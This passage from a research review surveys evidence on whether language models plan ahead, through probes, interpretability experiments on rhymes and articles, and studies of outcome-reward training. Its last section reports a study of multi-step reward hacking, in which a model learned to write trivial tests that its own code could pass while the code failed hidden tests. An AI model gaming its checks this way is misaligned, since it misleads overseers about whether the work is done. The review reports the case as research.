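| Parameters | Reduction in loss from an ordinary transformer | Reduction in loss from the control |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.68 billion | 0.068 | 0.020 |

The advantage over ordinary transformers grows with model size, as Monea and colleagues emphasize, but the advantage over the control stays at about 0.02. The growth therefore seems to come from the extra computation, not from separating the two jobs, and is only weak support for the idea that storage takes up more of a larger model's capacity.

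Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, avoided the extra computation by dividing the layers into two stacks with separate parameters. The first stack stores information, and every layer of the second reads the first stack's final output to make the prediction. With the same computation and the same number of parameters outside the vocabulary tables, this design beat an ordinary transformer by 0.074 at 11.5 million parameters, 0.079 at 27 million, 0.064 at 92 million and 0.042 at 327 million. The advantage shrank above 27 million parameters. Kim attributes part of the advantage to dividing the layers and reading only the first stack's final output.

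Kim's separated networks also store information that is useful later. For example, suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats "Ada". At "Lovelace", the first stack records that the previous token was "Ada". When "Ada" appears again, the second stack can use that record to predict "Lovelace". Kim disabled the three attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that did most of this recording. Across the separated networks, this raised the loss on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier text by 0.095 to 0.202, while disabling control heads raised it by 0.007 to 0.020.

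These results suggest that storing and predicting compete for capacity, as commenters on the janus post argued. They don't measure how much a model would lose without the gradient from later tokens, because neither architecture removes it.

### Storing information without naming a later token

Rofin and colleagues also looked for pre-caching in a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, without retraining it. They studied 14,565 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks hidden states into parts people can often interpret. They removed each feature at tokens where it was highly active, then compared the change in the next prediction with the total change in later predictions.

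The later changes came to about 1% of the immediate one for a feature that responds to the article "An", and about 13,700 times the immediate one for a feature related to class and method definitions in code. Features related to code or formal structure were common at both extremes.

Next, Rofin and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict tokens further ahead from the same hidden states. It relied more on features with mostly immediate effects than on features with mostly delayed ones. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, since the information used to predict later tokens seems to come mainly from features that help predict the next one.

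But the formula can use only information that helps predict a later token by itself. A record that the previous token was "Ada" doesn't reveal what will come five tokens later, and becomes useful only if "Ada" appears again. The result therefore doesn't rule out pre-caching that the formula can't detect. It also means that finding a later word in a hidden state isn't enough to show that the model computed it for later use.

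## Evidence of planning inside language models

A model's hidden states can encode information about a later word without that information affecting whether the model writes the word. Researchers have looked for such an effect mainly in rhyming couplets, sentences where "a" or "an" has to match the noun that follows, and computer code.

### Reading later tokens from hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from a model's hidden states. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict tokens at least two positions ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's later output more than 48% of the time. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used probes to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length,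 from the hidden states of the prompt, before the model has written anything. When a probe succeeds, Dong and colleagues conclude that the model is planning its response.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a probe could also predict many later tokens of a model that always writes the same token or counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though neither task takes planning. They also checked one of the findings by Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. A small network could often predict which of four common animals would appear from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had used, the network scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

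Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the hidden states at that token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these states determined the animal, the model should have switched. No model wrote the other prompt's animal in more than 10% of cases, and most of the time the original animal didn't change. The swap covered only one token, so the choice could still depend on information stored earlier in the prompt. But the position where the probe had successfully predicted the animal had little influence on which animal the model wrote. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. For example, one model introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives fit many other animals.

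A powerful probe may also work out the answer itself from information in the hidden state. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, therefore avoid training a predictor. They compress the hidden states at two places into two short codes and count how often each pair of codes occurs. From these counts they calculate mutual information, which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If each code had two equally likely values, the mutual information would be one bit if the codes always matched and zero if they were unrelated.

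Researchers trained small transformers purely on likelihood, some with extra targets for later tokens. They then measured the mutual information between what a model had computed before writing its first token and its final-layer states at later tokens. For sentences from an artificial grammar, this had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens later. For paths through a graph, it stayed comparatively high. On short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first, as one would expect from a model that works backward from the goal.

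Each graph contained two correct paths and one decoy. On short paths, the early states of the next-token models shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On longer paths, where these models succeeded only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. For models trained on several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.3 on short paths and 1.8 on longer ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret this as awareness of alternative branches. A simpler possibility is that the models search backward from the goal. Such a search would come across both correct paths, so a model may hold information about the unused one without comparing the two.

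Mutual information also shares the main weakness of probes. A model that counts upward from a random even number would show high mutual information far into the future without planning ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore use it only to compare cases, not as a direct measure of planning.

### Forward and backward planning

To avoid this weakness, Hanna and Ameisen define planning causally. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning only, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was.

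Forward planning without backward planning only stores information for later positions. Backward planning is anticipation, which next-token likelihood already encourages. People who write couplets lead up to their rhymes, so a model that only predicts human couplets should do so too. Neither kind of planning shows that a model chooses tokens for their effects.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released by Anthropic in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, expected the model to write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme at the last word, rather than settle on a rhyme first and write toward it.

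The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to imitate the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. The researchers traced which features activate which others to form a hypothesis about how the model had arrived at a word, then tested it by suppressing or strengthening features in the real model.

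The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for the sound of "it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the line end in "green" by suppressing the features for both words and adding a "green" feature found in another poem. This worked only at the line break.

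The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, the original second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, the model wrote a different line in which the word made sense, "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

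This meets both conditions and is still the clearest example of backward planning over a whole line, but it is less informative about how often models plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they say the cases they present are selected successes. The injections show what the model does when such a representation is present, but they don't measure how often it forms one unaided.

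### Articles and couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds of planning in five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task resembles the "She works as" example. The model continues "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article depends on "accountant", a word it hasn't written yet. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, but the two smallest did so by always writing "a". Where "an" was correct, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did somewhat better than the two smallest, and the largest was right more than 80% of the time.

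The smaller models could often predict the noun but didn't use it to choose the article. When the experimenters supplied the correct article, even the smallest models named the expected profession fairly often. In a similar task, the prompt describes four of five dogs leaving, and the model has to write "is" before "1". Small models got the number right but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

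In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default. Boosting randomly chosen active features didn't improve the results.

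Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, because of how the network happens to represent the two words. They froze all the other features and repeated the changes. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through the intermediate features for articles. The model therefore estimates the profession before it chooses the article, as a good next-token predictor should.

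The mechanism didn't extend evenly to other tasks. In Spanish, where "el" or "la" has to match the coming noun, no model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and few features for the planned noun were active. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, the experimenters replaced the features for one noun with those for another. The models switched to the other noun's measure word in about 20% to 52% of cases, with larger models generally switching more often. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in the training text, and have no single mechanism for it.

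Couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as rhymes. The larger models usually began the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. This carried the rhyme sound into the second line, where it stayed active until the model wrote a rhyming word.

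To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened a different one. The larger models then ended the next line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If they had also planned backward, the words they wrote before the rhyme should have suited it better than the original words did. But with the new rhyme still strengthened, the models ended on it about equally often after either set of words.

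In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active shortly before the model wrote it. Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced whole phrases that suited the word, like "in the night" or "a recurring dream". Even with the largest model, only about 10% of the results made sense, contained the word and had earlier wording adapted to fit it.

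### The last word and the line break

Two further studies seem to disagree about how common planning is. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report it in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found what they call a causally active planning site at the line break in only one, Google's Gemma-3-27B.

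Maar and colleagues used steering to change the rhymes that models produced. For example, they averaged the hidden states at the last word of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's hidden state at a single token of a new first line. For one line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B completed the couplet with "every trick" without steering and "sun and rain" with it. When applied to the last word of the first line, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally rhymed. The only exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, where steering was much less effective. These models were also the worst at rhyming.

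Ma and Rui used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with the state from a different prompt. For instance, they ran the model on a line ending in "fright" and inserted the state from a version ending in "fear". The table shows, for four of their models, how often the second line used the inserted rhyme when they replaced one token's states at all layers.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
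|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

When researchers replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B, the last word of the first line lost its influence on the rhyme around layer 30, just as the line break gained it. Five attention heads do most of the copying of the rhyme from the word to the line break. The other models continue to rely on the last word of the first line while they generate the second. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could also read the coming rhyme from the line break, but the models made almost no use of the information at that position.

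The two methods could have led to different answers. Patching inserts a state that the model actually produced, which keeps the result realistic but discards everything else in the token's original state. Steering keeps the original state and adds an average over many lines, which removes the details of any one line. Multiplying that average by 1.5 can push the state further than a real prompt would, so steering may work on information that the model normally uses little. When either change is made at the line break, later tokens can still read the unaltered last word. Strong steering may overcome this where patching fails. In Gemma-3-27B, steering single layers at the line break redirected 85–95% of rhymes, while patching single layers peaked at 63%.

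The two papers disagree over whether an effect at the last word counts as planning. Their measurements largely agree, so the choice of method doesn't explain the disagreement. When Ma and Rui repeated their test with steering, the line break again mattered in Gemma-3-27B but not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in only two models, Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, and Ma and Rui hadn't tested the second.

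If steering a model's hidden state at the last word of one line changes the rhyme in the next, that isn't by itself evidence of planning. Suppose the first line ends in "brick". A model that improvises still has to attend to "brick" when it reaches the end of the second line, so if the hidden state at "brick" has been changed to resemble "pain", this model will also write "rain".

A second test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model for a new final word. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model no longer has any reason to rhyme with "brick". All 23 models still ended such lines with the original rhyme sound more often than chance would predict, because the words before the rhyme had made it a natural ending. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme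 about as reliably, even though their first lines were about the same subjects as before, which suggests that a shared topic did not cause the effect.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who found little backward planning in couplets. Their test left the first line in place and kept strengthening the new rhyme, which may have hidden any contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made that contribution easier to detect. But their test doesn't show how early the preparation began. "Bathed in a golden" already makes "light" likely, and a model could write those words near the end of the line without having planned the beginning. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the steering effect in four couplets, and they usually affected the model's choices only toward the end of the line.

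In most of these open models, the required rhyme influences some of the words before it, while the model keeps attending to the first line. Planning a particular word, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit", seems to be rarer. When Maar and colleagues steered between the rhyming words "night" and "light", they changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B.

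Their other task used questions with answers like "an eye" or "a heart". Steering toward the other noun changed both the article and the answer in all 23 models. In a harder version, Gemma3 27B had to say how many keys were left after someone lost four of seven. Steering toward "1" made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers inserted "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't have produced the wrong number. But the effect was unusually strong for this question. Across all questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number only 9% of the time.

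### Base models and post-training

Most of this evidence can't show what next-token pretraining produces by itself, because any planning in these models may come from later training. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through post-training, and Hanna and Ameisen did their internal analyses on instruction-tuned models. At least one of Ma and Rui's models, Qwen3-32B, has no public base version. Comparisons with base models are therefore important.

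Maar and colleagues made the widest comparison, testing both base and instruction-tuned versions of every model except Qwen3 32B. All 11 base models wrote second lines that led up to their rhymes, and all changed their articles when steered toward a different noun. The two model sizes that used the line break did so in both versions. Next-token pretraining therefore seems to be enough for this kind of anticipation, although recent pretraining text may include output from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

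Instruction-tuned versions generally scored higher. They rhymed more often, and steering changed more of the words in their second lines. But the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet, so a model that follows instructions better will attempt a rhyme more often. The planning scores all rise with rhyming success, and some of these correlations weaken when only reliable rhymes count. Part of the difference may therefore reflect better instruction following. On questions with a strongly implied answer, instruction tuning did not clearly affect how well steering changed the answer.

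Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned models on behavior only, without looking inside the base models. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, base models were slightly better at choosing "an". Instruction-tuned models were much better at choosing "is" in the arithmetic task, although the base models could work out the number. If instruction tuning improved planning in general, it should have improved performance on both tasks. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each version does best on text that resembles its training data, since definitions are common in ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

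Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked inside both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. They searched for features that promote a token the model will write later. They counted this as planning only if suppressing such a feature changed the next token and at least one token in between, and also kept the later token from appearing. By this standard, the instruction-tuned version improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

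The results on programming problems were mixed. The researchers could classify 24 of the 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to specify element 1, the second item in each pair. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket without specifying what to sort by.

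The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It often planned too, but less well than the instruction-tuned model. For a formula that needed the factor n + 2, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features gave the right answer. In another problem, it was going to write "max" where the instruction-tuned model was going to write "sort". Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists in the base model.

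That conclusion fits the other comparisons, but the real difference is smaller than the reported one. The researchers chose only problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved, so its score was 100% by design, and the planning problems may have been harder. Their test for planning is also less specific than injecting a new rhyme. If suppression leads the model to write a different program, the later token may be missing only because the new program doesn't need it.

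None of these comparisons isolates the effect of outcome reward, because instruction tuning can mix several training methods. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, since teacher forcing supplies the correct "an" even when the model failed to prepare for "accountant". But the loss on "an" already penalizes that failure, and they did not test whether reinforcement learning increases the pressure to plan.

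### How many tokens ahead

When a model chooses between "a" and "an", it plans as far as the second token ahead. In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" is the seventh word after the line break where its features first appear. In Ma and Rui's couplets, Gemma-3-27B carries the rhyme from the line break to the rhyming word, which comes eight tokens later on average. In the sorting program, "1" comes eight tokens after the comma and eleven after the token where its feature first appears.

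Nainani and colleagues trace one plan much further back, to a feature on the word "find" in the problem statement, more than 160 tokens before the formula it is supposed to affect. Because the feature is in the model's first layer, it more likely reflects how the model processes the task than a decision about a later digit.

These distances come from texts in which something later is unusually predictable, like a rhyme at the end of a line. Ma and Rui also trained probes on passages from a general text collection. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guessing from overall word frequencies, though they did far better at about the same distance in couplets.

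Planning properties of a whole response, such as its length, would require looking much further ahead, but Dong and colleagues' evidence for this comes from probes. Hanna and Ameisen find that planning several tokens ahead is rare in the Qwen-3 family even at 14 billion parameters, though it becomes more common with size. The largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and the only proprietary one dates from 2024, so current models may well plan further ahead.

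## What changes when outcome reward is added after pretraining

Researchers can isolate the effect of outcome reward by pretraining a model on next-token likelihood, training it further with only a reward for correct answers, and comparing the model before and after the second stage. Artificial tasks suit this best because the researchers know everything the model saw in pretraining.

### Rare worked answers

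In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis and colleagues train a transformer to find the product of 50 numbers that are each +1 or −1. Some training texts give only the final product. Others write out the running product after each number, so the worked answer for −1, +1, −1 is −1, −1, +1. Each step of a worked answer takes a single multiplication, so the model learns these texts quickly. Giving the product directly requires combining all 50 numbers in one prediction, which theorists believe takes exponentially many examples to learn. The model never learns to do this and guesses instead.

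When a quarter of the training texts were worked answers, a model that always wrote its most probable token was still right only half the time after about 10 million texts. The model had learned to write correct worked answers, but training on next-token likelihood gave them a total probability of only a quarter, matching their share of the training texts. Because the model always took the most probable token, it never wrote them.

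Suppose worked answers make up a share p of the texts and short answers make up the rest. Every worked answer begins with the first number in the string, and so do about half of the short answers. Once the model has written that number, the probability that the answer continues is p / (p + (1 − p)/2), or 2p/(1 + p). For p = 1/4 this is 0.4, so the model stops after one token. Continuing is more probable than stopping only when p is above 1/3.

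Outcome reward raises p, the share of worked answers, because every worked answer earns the reward but only half of the short guesses do. If the model trains again on its successful answers, p rises to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a worked answer. The table shows the calculation for a model that starts with 1% worked answers.

| Round of training on successes | Share of worked answers | Accuracy with random sampling | Accuracy when always writing the most probable token |
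|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% |

The last column jumps even though the underlying change is gradual. In the experiment that began with a quarter, accuracy rose from chance to 100% soon after the switch to reinforcement learning, and answers grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model made of linear predictors, the whole procedure is efficient unless worked answers are exponentially rare.

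The reward favors continuing over stopping because of what comes later, which next-token training on the original mixture couldn't do. But the trained model doesn't have to represent those consequences. It only needs a stronger tendency to continue, and once it continues, it makes 50 easy predictions instead of one very hard one. Next-token training on selected answers is enough to strengthen that tendency, as in the A/B example.

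The same method raised small models' accuracy on multiplication problems from almost 0% to almost 100% when 10% or 25% of the training examples showed the working. It failed for seven-digit numbers with 10% worked examples because, in three attempts, the model never learned to produce the working during pretraining, so reward could not reinforce it. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school math problems, only 5% of which came with written solutions. Training with reward quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model that had seen written solutions for all the problems. The model then kept improving, and its solutions looked different from those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that it learned this kind of solution during its original pretraining.

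### Paths through a memorized graph

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) train a one-layer transformer to write a path between a given start and target in a fixed graph of 100 nodes. They first train it on ten random paths for each of about a fifth of the possible start-target pairs. They test it on the remaining pairs.

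Assume that the model's prediction depends only on the current node and the target, which is consistent with the observed attention patterns. The best supervised solution then provably gives each next node the share it had in the training paths with that current node and target. Suppose the data contain the paths 1→2→3 and 3→4. Node 2 leads to node 4 through node 3, but no training path to 4 passes through 2. The training loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model would predict at node 2 when the target is node 4.

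With outcome reward alone, policy gradient training amounts to supervised training on the valid paths the model itself generates. Its advantage comes from exploration, since the model may happen to write a new path, such as 1→2→3→4, and then learn from it. Scoring whole paths matters here because the score determines which new paths to keep. In the experiments, policy gradient training raised accuracy on new pairs, while more supervised training on the original paths lowered it.

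The policy gradient also reduced the variety of the model's answers. Suppose two next nodes both lead to the target and each has a probability of 0.5. When the model samples one and completes the path, the update makes that node more likely. The other node would have gained just as much if sampled, so the changes cancel on average. But chance differences build up, and once one node is much more likely, the model rarely samples the other. Wang and colleagues prove that variety keeps shrinking in expectation even after every answer is correct. Their model eventually wrote a single path for each pair, and further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs. A KL penalty preserved more variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

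Q-learning can avoid this loss of variety. It treats each logit as an estimate of future reward and moves it toward the immediate reward plus the highest logit at the next step. These updates pass information about later success back one step at a time, so Q-learning resembles lookahead more closely than the policy gradient does.

With outcome reward alone, however, Q-learning failed almost completely. After the model writes a connection that doesn't exist, its estimate at the new node can't reflect the mistake, because that estimate depends only on the new node and the target. The model therefore values an impossible move as highly as the best move that could follow it. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a given target, the logits of all the other nodes are equal at any stable solution.

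Two changes to the reward fixed this. The model received 1 for reaching the target, whether or not the whole path was valid, and lost 1 for each nonexistent connection it used. The logits then approached 1 for nodes that were connected to the current node and able to reach the target, 0 for nodes that met only one condition, and −1 for nodes that met neither. All nodes that met both conditions ended up with equal logits, which preserved variety, and accuracy on new pairs was much better than with the policy gradient.

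Even with this solution, the model does not search when it writes a path. Its weights store which nodes connect and which can reach the target, and it adds the two pieces of information. The model learned during training where each step can lead, much as next-token models did in the experiments where they memorized a large graph.

### New abilities or more frequent old ones

In the parity task, the model could write correct worked answers before it received any reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same is true of full-size models. It compares models before and after outcome reward using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

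The reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then did better as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, reward training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

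A two-problem example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After reward training, it solves the first 80% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time.

| | One attempt, average | 256 attempts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward | 15.5% | 96% |
| After reward | 40% | 51% |

The base model solves the second problem in 1% of attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or 92%. The trained model almost never solves it, even with 256 attempts.

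Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school math questions it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. Coding problems, where a program must pass many tests, showed the same pattern. Increasing the randomness in the reward-trained models' outputs helped a little but didn't close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with a very small weight left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made the share of problems solved in 128 attempts much lower, contrary to what the graph experiments would suggest.

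Yue and colleagues also claim that the base model already contains the reasoning paths of the reward-trained model. Their evidence is that the base model assigns high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this for only two problems, with 16 answers each. Because a base model assigns some probability to every possible text, "already contains" has to mean "produces within a practical number of attempts". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model given much longer reward training would overtake the base model.

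### Shortcuts that the base model did not use

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a task that let them check every step of a model's work. The task uses an artificial grammar of 20 letters, each of which can expand into certain strings. The model has to reduce a long string to one letter by reversing these expansions. For example, if b can expand into dff, the model may replace dff with b. It writes the whole string before and after each change, so long solutions use up its limit of 256 tokens.

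Pretraining showed the model only single replacements. Some test problems were too long to solve that way within the limit, so the model needed shortcuts. Suppose ae reduces to c, and bc reduces to a. The model can then go from bae to a without writing bc, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro. It can also save space by making two separate replacements at once.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After training with outcome reward, it could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. At first the reward mostly strengthened single replacements. Macros became more common after about 5,000 updates and overtook single replacements after about 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier in training.

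The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could also succeed with replacements that broke the rules. Under this reward, next-token training on successful answers improved faster than reinforcement learning at first, but then stopped improving and continued to produce many invalid replacements.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and four succeed. The same invalid replacement appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. Next-token training on the successes makes this replacement more likely, because it copies everything in them. The reinforcement learning method multiplies each success by +1 and each failure by −1, so the replacement's total is 2 − 3 = −1 and it becomes less likely. The results differ because the baseline lets the model learn from its failures too.

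The trained model's macros might be memorized strings, since the letters never change. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, which had to simplify logical circuits with new variable names each time. They first taught it to remove one logic gate per step. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fit within the token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After training with outcome reward, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems in each of four groups of increasing length, within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a macro. The model also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required in 7 of 9 cases, so it had learned more than a list of strings.

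These results and those of Yue and colleagues can both be right. Abdulsalam and colleagues designed problems that the starting model could not finish with its usual method, and mixed them with easier ones where it could earn reward while discovering shortcuts. Benchmark problems can often be solved with methods that already appear in pretraining text, so reward can raise scores without the model combining them in a new way. Whether a macro counts as a new ability or a new arrangement of old ones depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

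Pretraining also limited which shortcuts the model could learn. Macros appeared earlier when the pretraining text contained long runs of reductions, and were much rarer when the text had a similar total number of reductions but fewer in a row. Wu and colleagues rewrote next-token training as one-step reinforcement learning and varied the pretraining loss of ordinary language models. They found that the choice of loss also affected later reward training. Models that concentrated their probability on fewer tokens improved more than models with more varied predictions, although one might expect variety to help exploration.

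Two related studies disagree about how much preparation a model needs before reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models had to combine facts stored in their weights with new facts in the prompt. Supervised training on the combined task gave 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap, but only if the model had first mastered using each kind of fact separately.

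*Select and Improve* (2026) tested reward on chains of small algebra problems, with each answer feeding into the next. Reward improved performance on chains of three to five problems if supervised training had included chains of two. When the earlier data contained no chains, reward produced no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems. One possible reason is that a model that never completes a chain by chance gets no reward, and so learns nothing.

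### When checking is easier than writing

Exploration explains how reward can add information when a program can check which answers are right, but not why reinforcement learning also helps when the reward comes from a model trained on the same data that was available for direct training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using pairs of summaries of online posts, with people's preferences between the two.

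The direct method makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one. The two-stage method first trains a reward model on the same pairs. The language model then writes 25 new summaries for each post, the reward model ranks them, and the direct method trains the language model on the best and worst. No person judges the new summaries, so the second stage adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum if the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of scores.

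Both methods used the same starting model, data and optimizer, but the two-stage method's win rate was still about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. Adding nearly twice as many new posts to the second stage hardly helped, so the gain didn't seem to come simply from having more samples.

Their explanation is that checking is often easier to learn than writing. You can check a route through a maze by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to write one you have to know which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the check from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds text that passes it.

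Blondel and colleagues left open whether a whole-text scorer or a next-token predictor is harder to learn. In this experiment, the whole-text scorer was easier to learn. It predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a scorer that added up token log-probabilities, although both started from the same checkpoint.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries of only two words, where there are few later words to account for, and the two-stage method gained about one percentage point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a particular reference summary appears in the model's summary in the same order. Scoring perfectly on this measure requires the reference, and a model that had the reference could simply reproduce it. The two-stage method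 brought no improvement in this test.

This result is some of the best evidence linking sequence-level reward to lookahead, because the advantage depended on how much text followed each choice. But it means premise 2 should be revised. Direct training already requires logits that account for later tokens, but it may need too much data to learn them. The evidence is also limited because two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve quality, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations may contribute.

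### Changing how far back reward reaches

A direct test of the incentive would keep the task and the model the same and change only how long an action receives credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *MONA*. They study multi-step reward hacking, where a system takes several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, such as preparing an easy test and then passing it.

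In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on how well they cover the problem. The second depends on whether the code passes the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with the second reward. The model learned to write correct tests that all had the same expected output, so trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a better set of hidden tests.

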